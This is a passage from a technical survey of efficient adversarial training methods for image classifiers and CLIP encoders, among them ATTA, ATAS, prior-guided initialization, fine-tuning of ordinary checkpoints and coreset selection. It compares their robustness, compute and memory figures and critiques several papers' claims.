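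Zheng and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 2/255, using ATTA-2 for 20 epochs. Training took 97 hours on one GPU, while free training had needed about 200 GPU-hours on older GPUs. Accuracy under PGD-100 was 43.5%, against 43.4% for free training, but clean accuracy was nearly four points lower. The stored perturbations may have contributed little, because each step was 1/255 and two steps can reach the full radius from zero within one epoch. The comparison has no PGD-2 run on the same schedule to isolate their effect.

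### A separate step size for each image

ATTA can collapse like other one-step methods if its steps are too long. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) traced the risk to particular training images. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, then trained networks on different parts of the ranking. As they lengthened the attack step, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first.

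Their method, ATAS, starts from ATTA's stored perturbation and takes one step, whose length depends on the image:

$$v_i \leftarrow \beta v_i + (1-\beta)\,\|\nabla_x L_i\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\gamma}{c + \sqrt{v_i}}$$

Here $v_i$ is a running average of the squared gradient size for image $i$, and $\beta$ is 0.5. On CIFAR-10, $c$ is 0.01 and $\gamma/c$ is 16/255, so an image with almost no gradient gets a step of about 16/255 and one with $\sqrt{v_i}$ = 0.01 gets 8/255. The attack already computes the gradient, so the rule needs no extra passes. ATTA collapsed with a fixed step of 8/255, but ATAS trained normally with a larger average step of 9.3/255.

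Huang and colleagues gave the fast methods similar training times and tested them with AutoAttack. The radius was 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, wide | Hours, wide | CIFAR-100, wide | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 36.0% | 41.2% | 2.31 | 19.6% | 40.8% | 22.4% |
| FGSM, random start | 43.0% | 0.0% | 1.67 | 0.0% | 43.6% | 0.0% |
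| ATTA-1 | 42.5% | 46.8% | 1.70 | 24.4% | 45.0% | 29.5% |
| ATAS | 45.4% | 48.7% | 1.63 | 25.0% | 46.0% | 30.1% |
| PGD-10 | 46.0% | 51.3% | 8.49 | 27.1% | – | – |

On the small CIFAR-10 network, ATTA was no more robust than training with a random start, but on the larger networks random-start training collapsed and ATTA did not. Part of this advantage probably comes from ATTA's shorter steps (4/255, compared with 10/255 for the random start) rather than from the stored perturbations themselves. However, a method that discards its perturbations can't shorten its steps that much without weakening the attack.

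ATAS did much worse in a later test. Teymourian and colleagues measured 41.9% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while Huang and colleagues report 50.0% for a similar network. At 12/255, accuracy under attack was 12.1% in the later test, varying by almost ten points between runs, and 38.1% in the original. Clean accuracy at 12/255 was 86.9% in the later test and 72.6% in the original, which again suggests a weak training attack. Misaligned perturbations or badly scaled steps could cause this, so ATAS may be easy to implement incorrectly.

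### Prior-guided initialization

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked how often training attacks fooled the network. The success rate fell sharply around epoch 20 with plain FGSM and after about 70 epochs with a random start, and robustness collapsed with it. PGD-2 training ran for all 110 epochs without this collapse. PGD-2 amounts to FGSM from a starting point that is already adversarial. They therefore looked for such a starting point that needed no extra gradient computation, which led them to stored perturbations.

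The researchers tried three ways to choose the starting perturbation. FGSM-BP starts from the previous batch's perturbations, which belong to other images. FGSM-EP uses the same image's perturbation from the previous epoch, as ATTA does. FGSM-MEP adds momentum, a decaying sum over all earlier epochs. They also added a penalty on the squared difference between the network's outputs at the starting and finished perturbations. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

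| Starting point | No penalty, best | No penalty, end | With penalty, best | With penalty, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.1% | 0.0% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Previous batch (BP) | 43.3% | 42.1% | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Previous epoch (EP) | 43.4% | 42.8% | 47.9% | 46.8% |
| Momentum (MEP) | 44.0% | 43.3% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

The stored starting point prevented the collapse and kept training time at 51 minutes. The penalty accounts for most of the further gain in robustness and raised the time to 73 minutes. It also prevented the collapse by itself, from a random start. The full method slightly beat PGD training, which scored 48.7% in 265 minutes.

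Momentum probably isn't the reason for FGSM-MEP's lead. If $s$ is the sign of the current gradient, $G$ the momentum and $\eta$ the starting point, the updates are

$$G \leftarrow \mu G + s, \qquad \delta = \mathrm{clip}(\eta + \alpha s), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(G))$$

Jia and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.3, so $G$, a decaying sum of signs, can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, in size. The old part $\mu G$ is therefore at most 0.43 and can't outweigh a new sign of 1. This means the sign of $G$ is always $s$, the next starting point is $\delta$, and FGSM-MEP is the same algorithm as FGSM-EP. The difference in their scores must come from variation between runs or from code that departs from the equations. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) describes the momentum as a sum of gradients. If those gradients keep their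 sizes, a large old one could outweigh a small new one, and the two methods would differ.

Starting from another image's perturbation worked almost as well as starting from the image's own. ATTA did lose eight points without alignment, but ATTA-1 moves each pixel value by only half the radius, so it depends heavily on where it starts. In Pan and Yao's 2026 comparison, three methods that start from universal perturbations, each meant to work on many images, scored 49.4% to 49.7% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. FGSM-PGI, their name for prior-guided initialization, scored 49.9%. A separate perturbation for each image therefore seems to add very little once the step is long enough.

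### How much storage the perturbations need

The table gives the storage at one byte per value, which is precise enough, and at four bytes per value, because most training code uses 32-bit numbers.

| Training set | Images | One byte per value | 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 154 MB | 614 MB |
| TinyImageNet | 100,000 | 1.2 GB | 4.9 GB |
| ImageNet, stored at 32 × 32 | 1.28 million | 3.9 GB | 15.7 GB |
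| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 1.28 million | 193 GB | 771 GB |
| Web-scale set, 224 × 224 | 1.3 billion | 196 TB | 783 TB |

Storing the padded CIFAR-10 images, as ATTA does, increases the first row by 56%.

Real programs use more memory than this. Pan and Yao measured peak memory of 2.5 GB for FGSM-PGI on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 GB for training with a random start. On TinyImageNet, the figures were 18.6 GB and 4.6 GB. The difference is about 7 bytes per stored value on CIFAR-10 and 11 on TinyImageNet, probably because the code keeps several 32-bit arrays. The methods with universal perturbations used 1.4 GB on CIFAR-10.

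Teymourian and colleagues ran out of memory with ATAS on an RTX 4090, which has 24 GB. One 32-bit copy of the TinyImageNet perturbations takes only 4.9 GB, so code that used less memory might well have fitted. The perturbations for full-size ImageNet, even at one byte per value, exceed the memory of any single card used by Teymourian and colleagues or Huang and colleagues.

Storing the perturbations on disk would require reading and rewriting all 193 GB every epoch, which Huang and colleagues say slows training significantly. They instead shrank each perturbation from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32, kept it in memory, and enlarged it again in the next epoch. This cuts storage by a factor of 49 and loses fine detail, but ATTA and ATAS still beat the random start on ImageNet. Jia and colleagues ran only FGSM-BP on ImageNet, because it stores perturbations for just one batch. At 8/255, it reached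 14.3% accuracy under PGD-50, while the random start fell to zero. At 2/255, it gained less than half a point over the random start and took 43% more training time.

### Heavy augmentation and short training runs

Crops and flips are easy to undo because they only move pixels. But ImageNet training usually crops a region of random size and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, so mapping the perturbation back to the original image requires resampling, which blurs its detail. Perturbations are even harder to reuse when augmentation blends two images, because the second image changes every epoch and the old perturbation fits only part of the new blend.

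The number of passes over the data sets a firmer limit. In a run of $E$ epochs without resets, the perturbations that ATTA-k trains on have received an average of $k(E+1)/2$ steps. With one step per epoch, the average is 15.5 steps in a 30-epoch run and two in a three-epoch run. If the network sees each image only once, ATTA-1 is ordinary one-step training with a small random start, and the program saves perturbations but never reuses them.

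Larger datasets also give a perturbation more time to go stale before it is reused. A CIFAR-10 network trained with 128 images per batch makes 391 weight updates before it returns to the same image. On a dataset of 1.3 billion images, a network would make about 40,000, even with a batch size of 32,768. The transfer rates above 0.93 come from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they may not hold over that many updates.

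## Adversarial fine-tuning of ordinary checkpoints (2020 to 2026)

Adversarial fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint, the saved weights of a network already trained in the ordinary way, and then trains the network on attacked images for only a few passes over the data.

### What the schedule saves

Suppose an adversarial epoch takes $m$ times as much computation as an ordinary one, and a fraction $f$ of the epochs are adversarial. Compared with the same number of ordinary epochs, the whole run takes

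$$1 + f(m-1)$$

times as much. For PGD-10, $m$ is 7.7 by the finer count. If 200 ordinary epochs come before 10 epochs of PGD-10, $f$ is just under 5% and the run takes 1.32 times the computation of 210 ordinary epochs.

| Schedule | Forward-pass units per image |
|---|---|
| 200 ordinary epochs | 600 |
| 200 ordinary epochs, then 10 of PGD-10 | 830 |
| 10 epochs of PGD-10 on an existing checkpoint | 230 |
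| 50 epochs of PGD-10 from random weights | 1,150 |
| 200 epochs of PGD-10 from random weights | 4,600 |

The combined schedule takes less than a fifth of the computation of 200 PGD-10 epochs. But Cheng and colleagues' PGD-10 network did better after 50 epochs than after 200, and the combined schedule takes only 28% less computation than a 50-epoch run. Wong and colleagues' 40 epochs of PGD-7 took 680 units, less than the combined schedule. Fine-tuning therefore saves the most computation when somebody else has already trained the checkpoint.

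### Adversarial pretraining and short fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning is almost as old as adversarial training. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced an attack of the same name, describes fine-tuning already trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial examples for five more epochs at half the learning rate. Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples could improve the networks' accuracy, while using FGSM examples lowered it.

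Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) showed in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* how much a good starting checkpoint can help, though theirs was already robust. They adversarially trained a wide residual network on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then adversarially fine-tuned it for five epochs. The fine-tuned network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 at 8/255 was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training from random weights. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 33.5% and 24.3%. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

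Pretraining on the shrunken ImageNet improved robustness but probably didn't reduce the total computation. The dataset has about 26 times as many images as CIFAR-10, so one epoch of pretraining takes about as much computation as 26 epochs of CIFAR-10 training. The computation is easier to justify if many tasks share the pretrained network.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the last layer, which gave 46.6% on CIFAR-10. This saves little computation, only about 2 of the 23 units per image with PGD-10, because the attack still has to backpropagate through the whole network to reach the pixels.

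One group reports that pretraining without an attack gave no substantial robustness. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, had more success with ordinary checkpoints, perhaps because they fine-tuned for twice as long and stayed on the same dataset. They trained a wide residual network for 200 ordinary epochs and then ten adversarial ones. In the adversarial phase, the learning rate starts low to preserve what the network has learned, rises for a few epochs, and then falls quickly.

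The fast drop in learning rate is meant to prevent overfitting. Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned one checkpoint with six schedules that differed only in how long the learning rate stayed at each level. Staying longer at each level raised robust accuracy on the training images and lowered it on the test images.

### Ten adversarial epochs against full training

The attack radius in these results is 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 2/255 on ImageNet.

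| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 min |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | 88.2% | 51.7% | 486 min |
| CIFAR-100, full PGD training | 62% | 20.5% | about 5,000 min |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuning | 68.2% | 23.3% | 486 min |
| ImageNet, full PGD training | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 h |
| ImageNet, fine-tuning | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 h |
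| ImageNet, fine-tuning from a checkpoint with extra data | 74.5% | 50.5% | 32 h |

The tenfold saving on the CIFAR datasets leaves out the ordinary training, which took about 750 minutes and so can't be part of the 486 minutes. Including it brings the total to about 1,240 minutes and reduces the saving to a factor of four. For ImageNet, Jeddi and colleagues started from a public ResNet-50, and anyone who does the same gets the full ninefold saving.

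The higher robustness on CIFAR-10 reflects a weak PGD baseline more than a benefit of fine-tuning. The PGD-7 network of Wong and colleagues and ATTA-1, both trained from random weights, came within about a point of the fine-tuned network. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned network was two points less robust than the fully trained one. Jeddi and colleagues tested their networks only with PGD-20, so these gaps might be different under AutoAttack.

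The last row of the table is the best evidence for adding robustness after ordinary training. Its checkpoint was trained on about a billion loosely labelled images before the same ten adversarial epochs on ImageNet. The extra images raised robust accuracy by 7.5 points and clean accuracy by 5, without any adversarial training on those images. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 images to the ordinary phase raised robust accuracy by only about one point.

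### Fifty to 300 epochs on ImageNet

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, noted that short fine-tuning had not matched the robustness of full adversarial training. They started much longer runs from ordinary checkpoints, with two attack steps at a radius of 4/255. They trained vision transformers (ViTs) and ConvNeXts, a modern type of convolutional network. In some, they replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a small stack of convolutions called a ConvStem. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy as they added each change.

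| Network | Random weights, 50 epochs | Ordinary checkpoint, 50 epochs | Plus heavy augmentation, 50 epochs | Same, 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, ConvStem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, ConvStem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

For the same amount of adversarial training, starting from the checkpoint rather than random weights raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points and clean accuracy by five to eight points across all six networks in this experiment. It also allowed ConvNeXt to train with heavy image augmentation, which failed from random weights.

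Increasing adversarial training from 50 epochs to 300 added another 2.0 to 5.7 points of robustness but took six times the computation, 2,100 forward-pass units per image instead of 350. A larger ConvNeXt gained less, going from 54.4% after 50 epochs to 56.1% after 250.

The 50-epoch runs are the better choice when compute is limited. An earlier recipe by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T for 110 epochs with one attack step, which took 550 units per image, and reached 44.4%. The 50-epoch ConvNeXt-T run took 350 units and reached 46.5%. The ConvStem versions save less because no public checkpoint existed for them. For the small networks, Singh and colleagues added 100 ordinary epochs after changing the first layer, which took another 300 units per image.

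Starting from a checkpoint also trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset changed robust accuracy here by only −0.4 to +0.2 points. The starting point probably matters less as the adversarial phase gets longer, although Jeddi and colleagues also used much more extra data.

A short additional training run can extend a network's robustness from one radius to a larger one. Singh and colleagues trained their 4/255 networks for 25 more epochs at 8/255. The largest reached 33.2%, compared with 28.7% for a transformer of similar size that Debenedetti and colleagues had trained at 8/255 for all 110 epochs.

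### Fine-tuning CLIP for 0.2% of its training cost

The case for fine-tuning is strongest for networks that took enormous computation to train. One such network is OpenAI's CLIP, whose image and text encoders turn their inputs into embeddings (lists of numbers). CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. It can classify images *zero-shot*, without training on the task, by comparing an image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Adversarial pretraining from scratch at this scale is possible but takes far more computation than fine-tuning.

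Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA, the first adversarial fine-tuning method for CLIP. It perturbs ImageNet photographs so that their embeddings match the wrong class names, then trains the image encoder to match them to the right ones. The original version trained for ten epochs, with two attack steps at a radius of 1/255.

This training considers only ImageNet's 1,000 class names, so it can distort how the encoder represents everything else. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed FARE, which uses neither labels nor text. If $\phi$ is the encoder in training and $\phi_0$ a frozen copy of the original, the loss for an image $x$ is

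$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The attack moves the image's embedding away from its original value, and training reduces that distance. If the loss were zero, the new encoder would give every clean training image the same embedding as the original encoder did.

FARE trains for two epochs on ImageNet with PGD-10, which Schlarmann and colleagues estimate takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The two epochs cover 2.6 million images at 11 passes each, while CLIP's 32 epochs covered 12.8 billion images at one pass each. By the same count, TeCoA's original schedule takes 0.3%. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) measured 3.0 hours for FARE and 4.1 hours for TeCoA with a small CLIP encoder on two RTX 3090 cards.

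Schlarmann and colleagues chose ten attack steps because they suspected that a short run needs a stronger attack, whereas two or three steps are enough in a 300-epoch run. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) support this in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, noting that TeCoA works better with ten steps and two epochs than with its original settings. The optimiser also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the steps.

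### Losses on other datasets

Schlarmann and colleagues trained a larger encoder with both methods, using ten attack steps and two epochs for each. They tested it on ImageNet and 13 other datasets with the first two attacks of AutoAttack.

| Encoder and training radius | ImageNet, clean | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
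| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA raised clean accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it by an average of 13 to 19 points on the other datasets, as one would expect if it fits the encoder to ImageNet's classes. FARE lowered it by an average of 6 to 12 points on those datasets. Losses were much larger on images unlike ImageNet's. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, accuracy fell from 62.6% to about 26% with TeCoA and 25% with FARE, even at the smaller radius.

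The learning rate affects how much of its original ability a checkpoint keeps after fine-tuning. For a small encoder trained using FARE with a perturbation size of 4/255, raising the learning rate tenfold increased ImageNet accuracy under attacks of the same size from 14.8% to 20.2%, but lowered clean zero-shot accuracy from 48.6% to 44.4%.

Other systems can use the fine-tuned encoder without being retrained. Schlarmann and colleagues put it into LLaVA, a language model that takes images through a frozen CLIP encoder. With encoders trained at 2/255, LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering tests fell from 76.2 to 71.1 with FARE and to 61.6 with TeCoA. In a separate test, an attack meant to make LLaVA write a chosen sentence succeeded every time with the original encoder and never with the FARE or TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255.

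### Keeping CLIP's pretraining objective

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that much of the damage comes from turning CLIP into an ImageNet classifier. Their method, AdvFLYP, continues CLIP's original training on attacked images, using a million captioned images from the web and two attack steps at 1/255. The attack perturbs a whole batch of images so that they no longer match their captions, and the encoder learns to match them again. The full version adds two penalties, one on changes in the embeddings and one on changes in how well each image matches the batch's captions.

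The table gives averages over 14 datasets. PMG-AFT is TeCoA with a penalty for departing from the original CLIP's predictions.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.1% | – |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% | 3.4% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% | 16.6% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% | 17.0% |
| AdvFLYP, no penalties | 54.3% | 34.9% | 19.0% |
| AdvFLYP, full | 55.8% | 37.7% | 20.4% |

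At 4/255, the full version scored only 4.0%, so its robustness barely extends beyond the radius used in training.

Detailed captions seem to matter more than web images. Xing and colleagues had another model describe each ImageNet photograph, then trained the encoder on those pairs with the same penalties. It scored 36.9% at 1/255, three points above PMG-AFT. Adding the web images raised the score by less than one more point. Using the pretraining loss with plain class names was slightly worse than TeCoA.

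When CLIP was fine-tuned without any attack, training on 100,000 ImageNet photographs lowered its average accuracy from 62.0% to 60.5%, while training on 100,000 web images left it at 62.1%. The choice of data can therefore lower accuracy by itself, but full AdvFLYP loses about six points even when trained on web images, so most of its loss must come from the adversarial training.

FARE's low robustness in this comparison probably reflects how Xing and colleagues trained it. They report fine-tuning with two attack steps, but FARE was designed for ten. Cui and colleagues kept each method's own settings and measured robust accuracy of 38.7% for FARE and 38.4% for TeCoA at 1/255 on a similar group of datasets. They also trained FARE and AdvFLYP on the same three million captioned photographs and tested them at 2/255. FARE had higher clean accuracy (59.4% versus 57.0%) and higher robust accuracy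 (30.1% versus 29.0%).

### Whether robustness requires changing the features

A fine-tuned encoder has to change to become robust, but larger changes don't always do more harm. Cui and colleagues scaled the embeddings of clean images to length 1 and compared them before and after fine-tuning. They also measured how many of the original CLIP's correct predictions each encoder still made under attack. AGFT, another method in the comparison, trains on the original CLIP's softened predictions instead of ImageNet labels.

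| Method | Squared distance from original embedding | Correct predictions kept under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FARE | 0.16 | 39.7% |
| TRAG | 0.24 | 46.3% |
| TeCoA | 0.44 | 34.5% |
| AGFT | 0.60 | 45.0% |

FARE stays closest to the original model and AGFT moves furthest from it, yet AGFT keeps more correct predictions under attack. Cui and colleagues' own method, TRAG, therefore penalises movement most in the directions that matter for matching images with text, rather than equally in every direction as FARE does. It finds these directions by measuring how the text encoder's output responds to small changes in its input.

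TRAG took 4.1 hours, about the same as TeCoA, plus six minutes of preparation. At a perturbation bound of 2/255, it averaged 59.6% accuracy on clean images and 35.1% under attack over 16 datasets, compared with 57.1% and 29.3% for FARE. Its clean accuracy was still six points below the original CLIP's 65.6%.

More data in the adversarial phase also helps. When Xing and colleagues increased AdvFLYP's training set from 100,000 captioned images to a million, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 31.8% to 37.7% and clean accuracy from 53.7% to 55.8%. Both were still rising at a million, so fine-tuning can probably add more robustness than it has with the short schedules used so far.

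## Attacking fewer images or using fewer steps (2021 to 2026)

Adversarial fine-tuning cuts the number of adversarial epochs, but it still attacks every image with the same number of steps in each of those epochs. Some of that work is probably wasted, because a network may already resist attacks on many of the images. Researchers have tried to avoid this waste by training on fewer images, attacking only part of each batch, and varying the number of steps.

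### Matching gradients with a coreset

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, proposed running adversarial training on a coreset. If $V$ is the full training set, they look for a subset $S$ and image weights $\gamma_j$ that minimize

$$\Big\|\sum_{i\in V}\nabla_\theta L(x_i+\delta_i)-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\,\nabla_\theta L(x_j+\delta_j)\Big\|$$

If the two sums were equal, the coreset would change the network's weights exactly as the full training set does. Finding the best subset is computationally intractable, so the paper uses two existing approximate methods. CRAIG picks images whose gradients resemble those of many others, and weights each by the number of images it represents. GradMatch repeatedly adds the image whose gradient best matches the remaining difference between the sums, then recomputes all the chosen images' weights.

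The gradients have to come from attacked images, so every selection starts with an attack on the whole training set, which is the work the method is meant to avoid. Dolatabadi and colleagues limit this cost in three ways:

- They use only the last layer's weight gradients, which take about as much computation as a forward pass.
- They select groups of 20 images instead of single images.
- They keep each coreset for several epochs, usually 20.

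Selecting images once with a ten-step attack takes about as much computation as 21 forward passes per image, compared with 23 for an epoch of PGD-10 training. Each selection is used for 20 epochs of training on half the data, so it adds about 9% to the computation. The CIFAR-10 experiments with PGD training used a one-step attack for selection, which reduces the added computation to about 1%.

Training begins with a warm start on the full dataset. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with a ResNet-18, the schedule had 120 epochs, including 36 for the warm start, and the coreset held half the images. The run took 50.5% as long as full training. This is consistent with skipping ahead after the warm start and training on the coreset for only the last 48 epochs, which would equal 60 full epochs of work in total. If so, the warm start accounts for 60% of the computation.

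Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, added a theoretical guarantee. After $T$ updates, the lowest loss reached exceeds the best possible loss by at most

$$\frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{\Delta}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Gamma_t$$

Here $\Gamma_t$ is the gradient mismatch at update $t$, $\Delta$ bounds the distance to the best weights, and $\sigma$ bounds how quickly the loss can change. Longer training shrinks the left-hand term, but the other shrinks only if the average mismatch does. The proof assumes a convex loss, so it motivates the selection rule but guarantees nothing about a deep network.

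### Half the images or half the epochs

The table compares full training with GradMatch coresets of half the data. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Experiment | Full data: clean | Robust | Minutes | Coreset: clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, PGD | 83.1% | 41.4% | 293 | 80.7% | 45.2% | 148 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRADES | 85.4% | 44.2% | 344 | 83.1% | 41.5% | 179 |
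| CIFAR-10, wide network, PGD | 86.3% | 45.5% | 2,713 | 83.5% | 42.2% | 1,364 |
| Same, half the epochs | 86.8% | 48.9% | 1,024 | 84.3% | 49.0% | 523 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-34, PGD | 67.1% | 40.5% | 855 | 65.2% | 40.7% | 404 |

On the wide network, halving the epochs worked much better than halving the data. The shorter run on all the images reached 48.9% robust accuracy in 1,024 minutes, while the full-length coreset run reached 42.2% in 1,364. The shorter run took less than half of the full run's 2,713 minutes, so the conditions may have differed, but it would still have been the better choice at 1,357 minutes. The long schedules probably led to overfitting, which may also explain why the ResNet-18 coreset run beat full PGD training by almost four points.

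Coresets still halved the time of the shortened run without losing robustness, though clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Dolatabadi and colleagues didn't test whether halving the epochs again, on all the images, would have worked as well. Choosing a new coreset every epoch instead of every ten raised robust accuracy from 49.0% to 49.8% and training time from 523 to 582 minutes.

They also found that in TRADES training on CIFAR-10, GradMatch gave lower robust error than random subsets at every subset size. Its selection of images therefore contributes something beyond making the dataset smaller.

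Coresets work with any attack, which is a clear advantage over one-step attacks, which suit a limit on each pixel value. Perceptual adversarial training, for example, limits the change in a learned measure of visual similarity. Using a 40% coreset on CIFAR-10 cut its training time from 1,683 to 787 minutes and lowered average accuracy under attacks not used in training from 48.0% to 46.1%. Coresets can also speed up one-step training. With a coreset, a run with a random start took 16 minutes instead of 31 and reached about the same robust accuracy, but clean accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

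### Pruning to 30% of the images

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, cut CIFAR-10 further, to 30% of its images, and CIFAR-100 to 50%. They used GradMatch and GLISTER, which searches for the training subset that gives the best performance on attacked validation images. With both methods, they chose a new subset every 20 epochs.

They also tested Bullet-Train, an earlier method that keeps all the images but concentrates the attack effort on images near the decision boundary, which the network classifies correctly only when they are not attacked. All the runs below trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES for 100 epochs.

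| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | AutoAttack | Speed-up | CIFAR-100 clean | AutoAttack | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 82.7% | 49.1% | – | 55.9% | 23.4% | – |
| Bullet-Train | 84.6% | 47.9% | 2.2 | 59.4% | 23.9% | 2.2 |
| GLISTER | 77.6% | 41.6% | 3.5 | 51.3% | 20.6% | 1.9 |
| GradMatch | 75.7% | 42.2% | 3.0 | 51.0% | 20.4% | 1.9 |
| GLISTER and Bullet-Train | 79.2% | 40.8% | 5.7 | 53.5% | 20.0% | 3.7 |

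On CIFAR-10, pruning lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about seven points and clean accuracy by five to seven, although Li and colleagues say it can give similar or better robustness. Doubling the GradMatch run to 200 epochs recovered only 1.4 points of robustness. Bullet-Train looks like the better choice, since on CIFAR-100 it was faster than either pruning method and lost no accuracy. The one-step method N-FGSM also lost much less robustness for a similar speed-up in Pan and Yao's tests.

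*Less is More* does not compare GLISTER and GradMatch with random subsets, so it is hard to tell how much they gain from choosing the images carefully. The paper mentions an earlier attempt to prune images by their loss, in which random subsets did better on accuracy, robustness and speed.

### Attacking part of each batch

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tried training on all the images but attacking only those in the coreset. For GradMatch on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 80.7% to 84.3%, but robust accuracy fell from 45.2% to 40.1%.

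Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, choose a new set of images to attack in every batch. They tested two rules for choosing them:

- The margin rule favours images near the decision boundary. The margin is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, and an image's chance of selection is proportional to one over the margin's absolute size.
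- The gradient-matching rule favours images whose weight gradients point in the same direction as the batch average. It never selects an image whose gradient points the opposite way.

For the first two epochs, the choice is random because the network's scores aren't yet informative. The loss combines the error on the attacked images with the error on clean versions of all the images in the batch. The experiments used PGD-10 to attack a quarter of each batch and PGD-40 to test the networks.

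| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST robust | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 11.6% |
| All images attacked | 97.8% | 91.1% | 78.7% | 38.0% |
| Random quarter | 97.4% | 89.0% | 71.3% | 30.2% |
| Quarter chosen by margin | 98.1% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| Quarter chosen by gradient | 98.3% | 90.8% | 73.5% | 32.2% |

The margin rule did best on CIFAR-10, scoring ten points above attacking a random quarter of the images and two above full PGD training. On MNIST, even attacking a random quarter came within about two points of full training.

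The CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence. The baseline was probably poorly trained, because it reached only 38% accuracy under PGD, and full PGD-10 training of a ResNet-18 usually reaches about 50%. The ordinary network's 11.6% is also suspiciously high, because multi-step attacks at this radius normally reduce such networks to about zero. Attacking a random quarter of the images gave lower clean accuracy than attacking all of them, although more clean training should have raised it. Ye and colleagues mention AutoAttack in their set-up but report no scores for it and no variation between runs.

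### What a partial attack saves

Ye and colleagues estimate that attacking a fraction $\rho$ of the images cuts the computation of PGD training by a factor of about $1/\rho$. This is true of the attack steps, but the network still has to update its weights on every image. With ten attack steps, the cost formula from the first section gives a saving of

$$\frac{23}{20\rho+3}$$

Setting $\rho$ = 0.3 reduces the computation for training by a factor of about 2.6, not 3.3. The experiments used $\rho$ = 0.25, which gives a factor of 2.9 instead of 4. The factor can never exceed 7.7, because PGD-10 training takes 7.7 times as much computation as ordinary training.

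Their loss reduces the saving further because it processes the selected images twice, once clean and once attacked. The denominator becomes $23\rho+3$, which lowers the factor at $\rho$ = 0.25 to 2.6. The margin rule adds little computation if the program reuses the clean forward pass. Gradient matching needs more time or memory because it requires a separate weight gradient for every image, whereas an ordinary backward pass produces only the sum or average of these gradients.

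The measured saving was even smaller. CIFAR-10 training took 198.5 minutes instead of 255.6, a 1.29-fold speedup that Ye and colleagues describe as nearly twofold. For MNIST, they claim a roughly threefold speedup but don't give the times.

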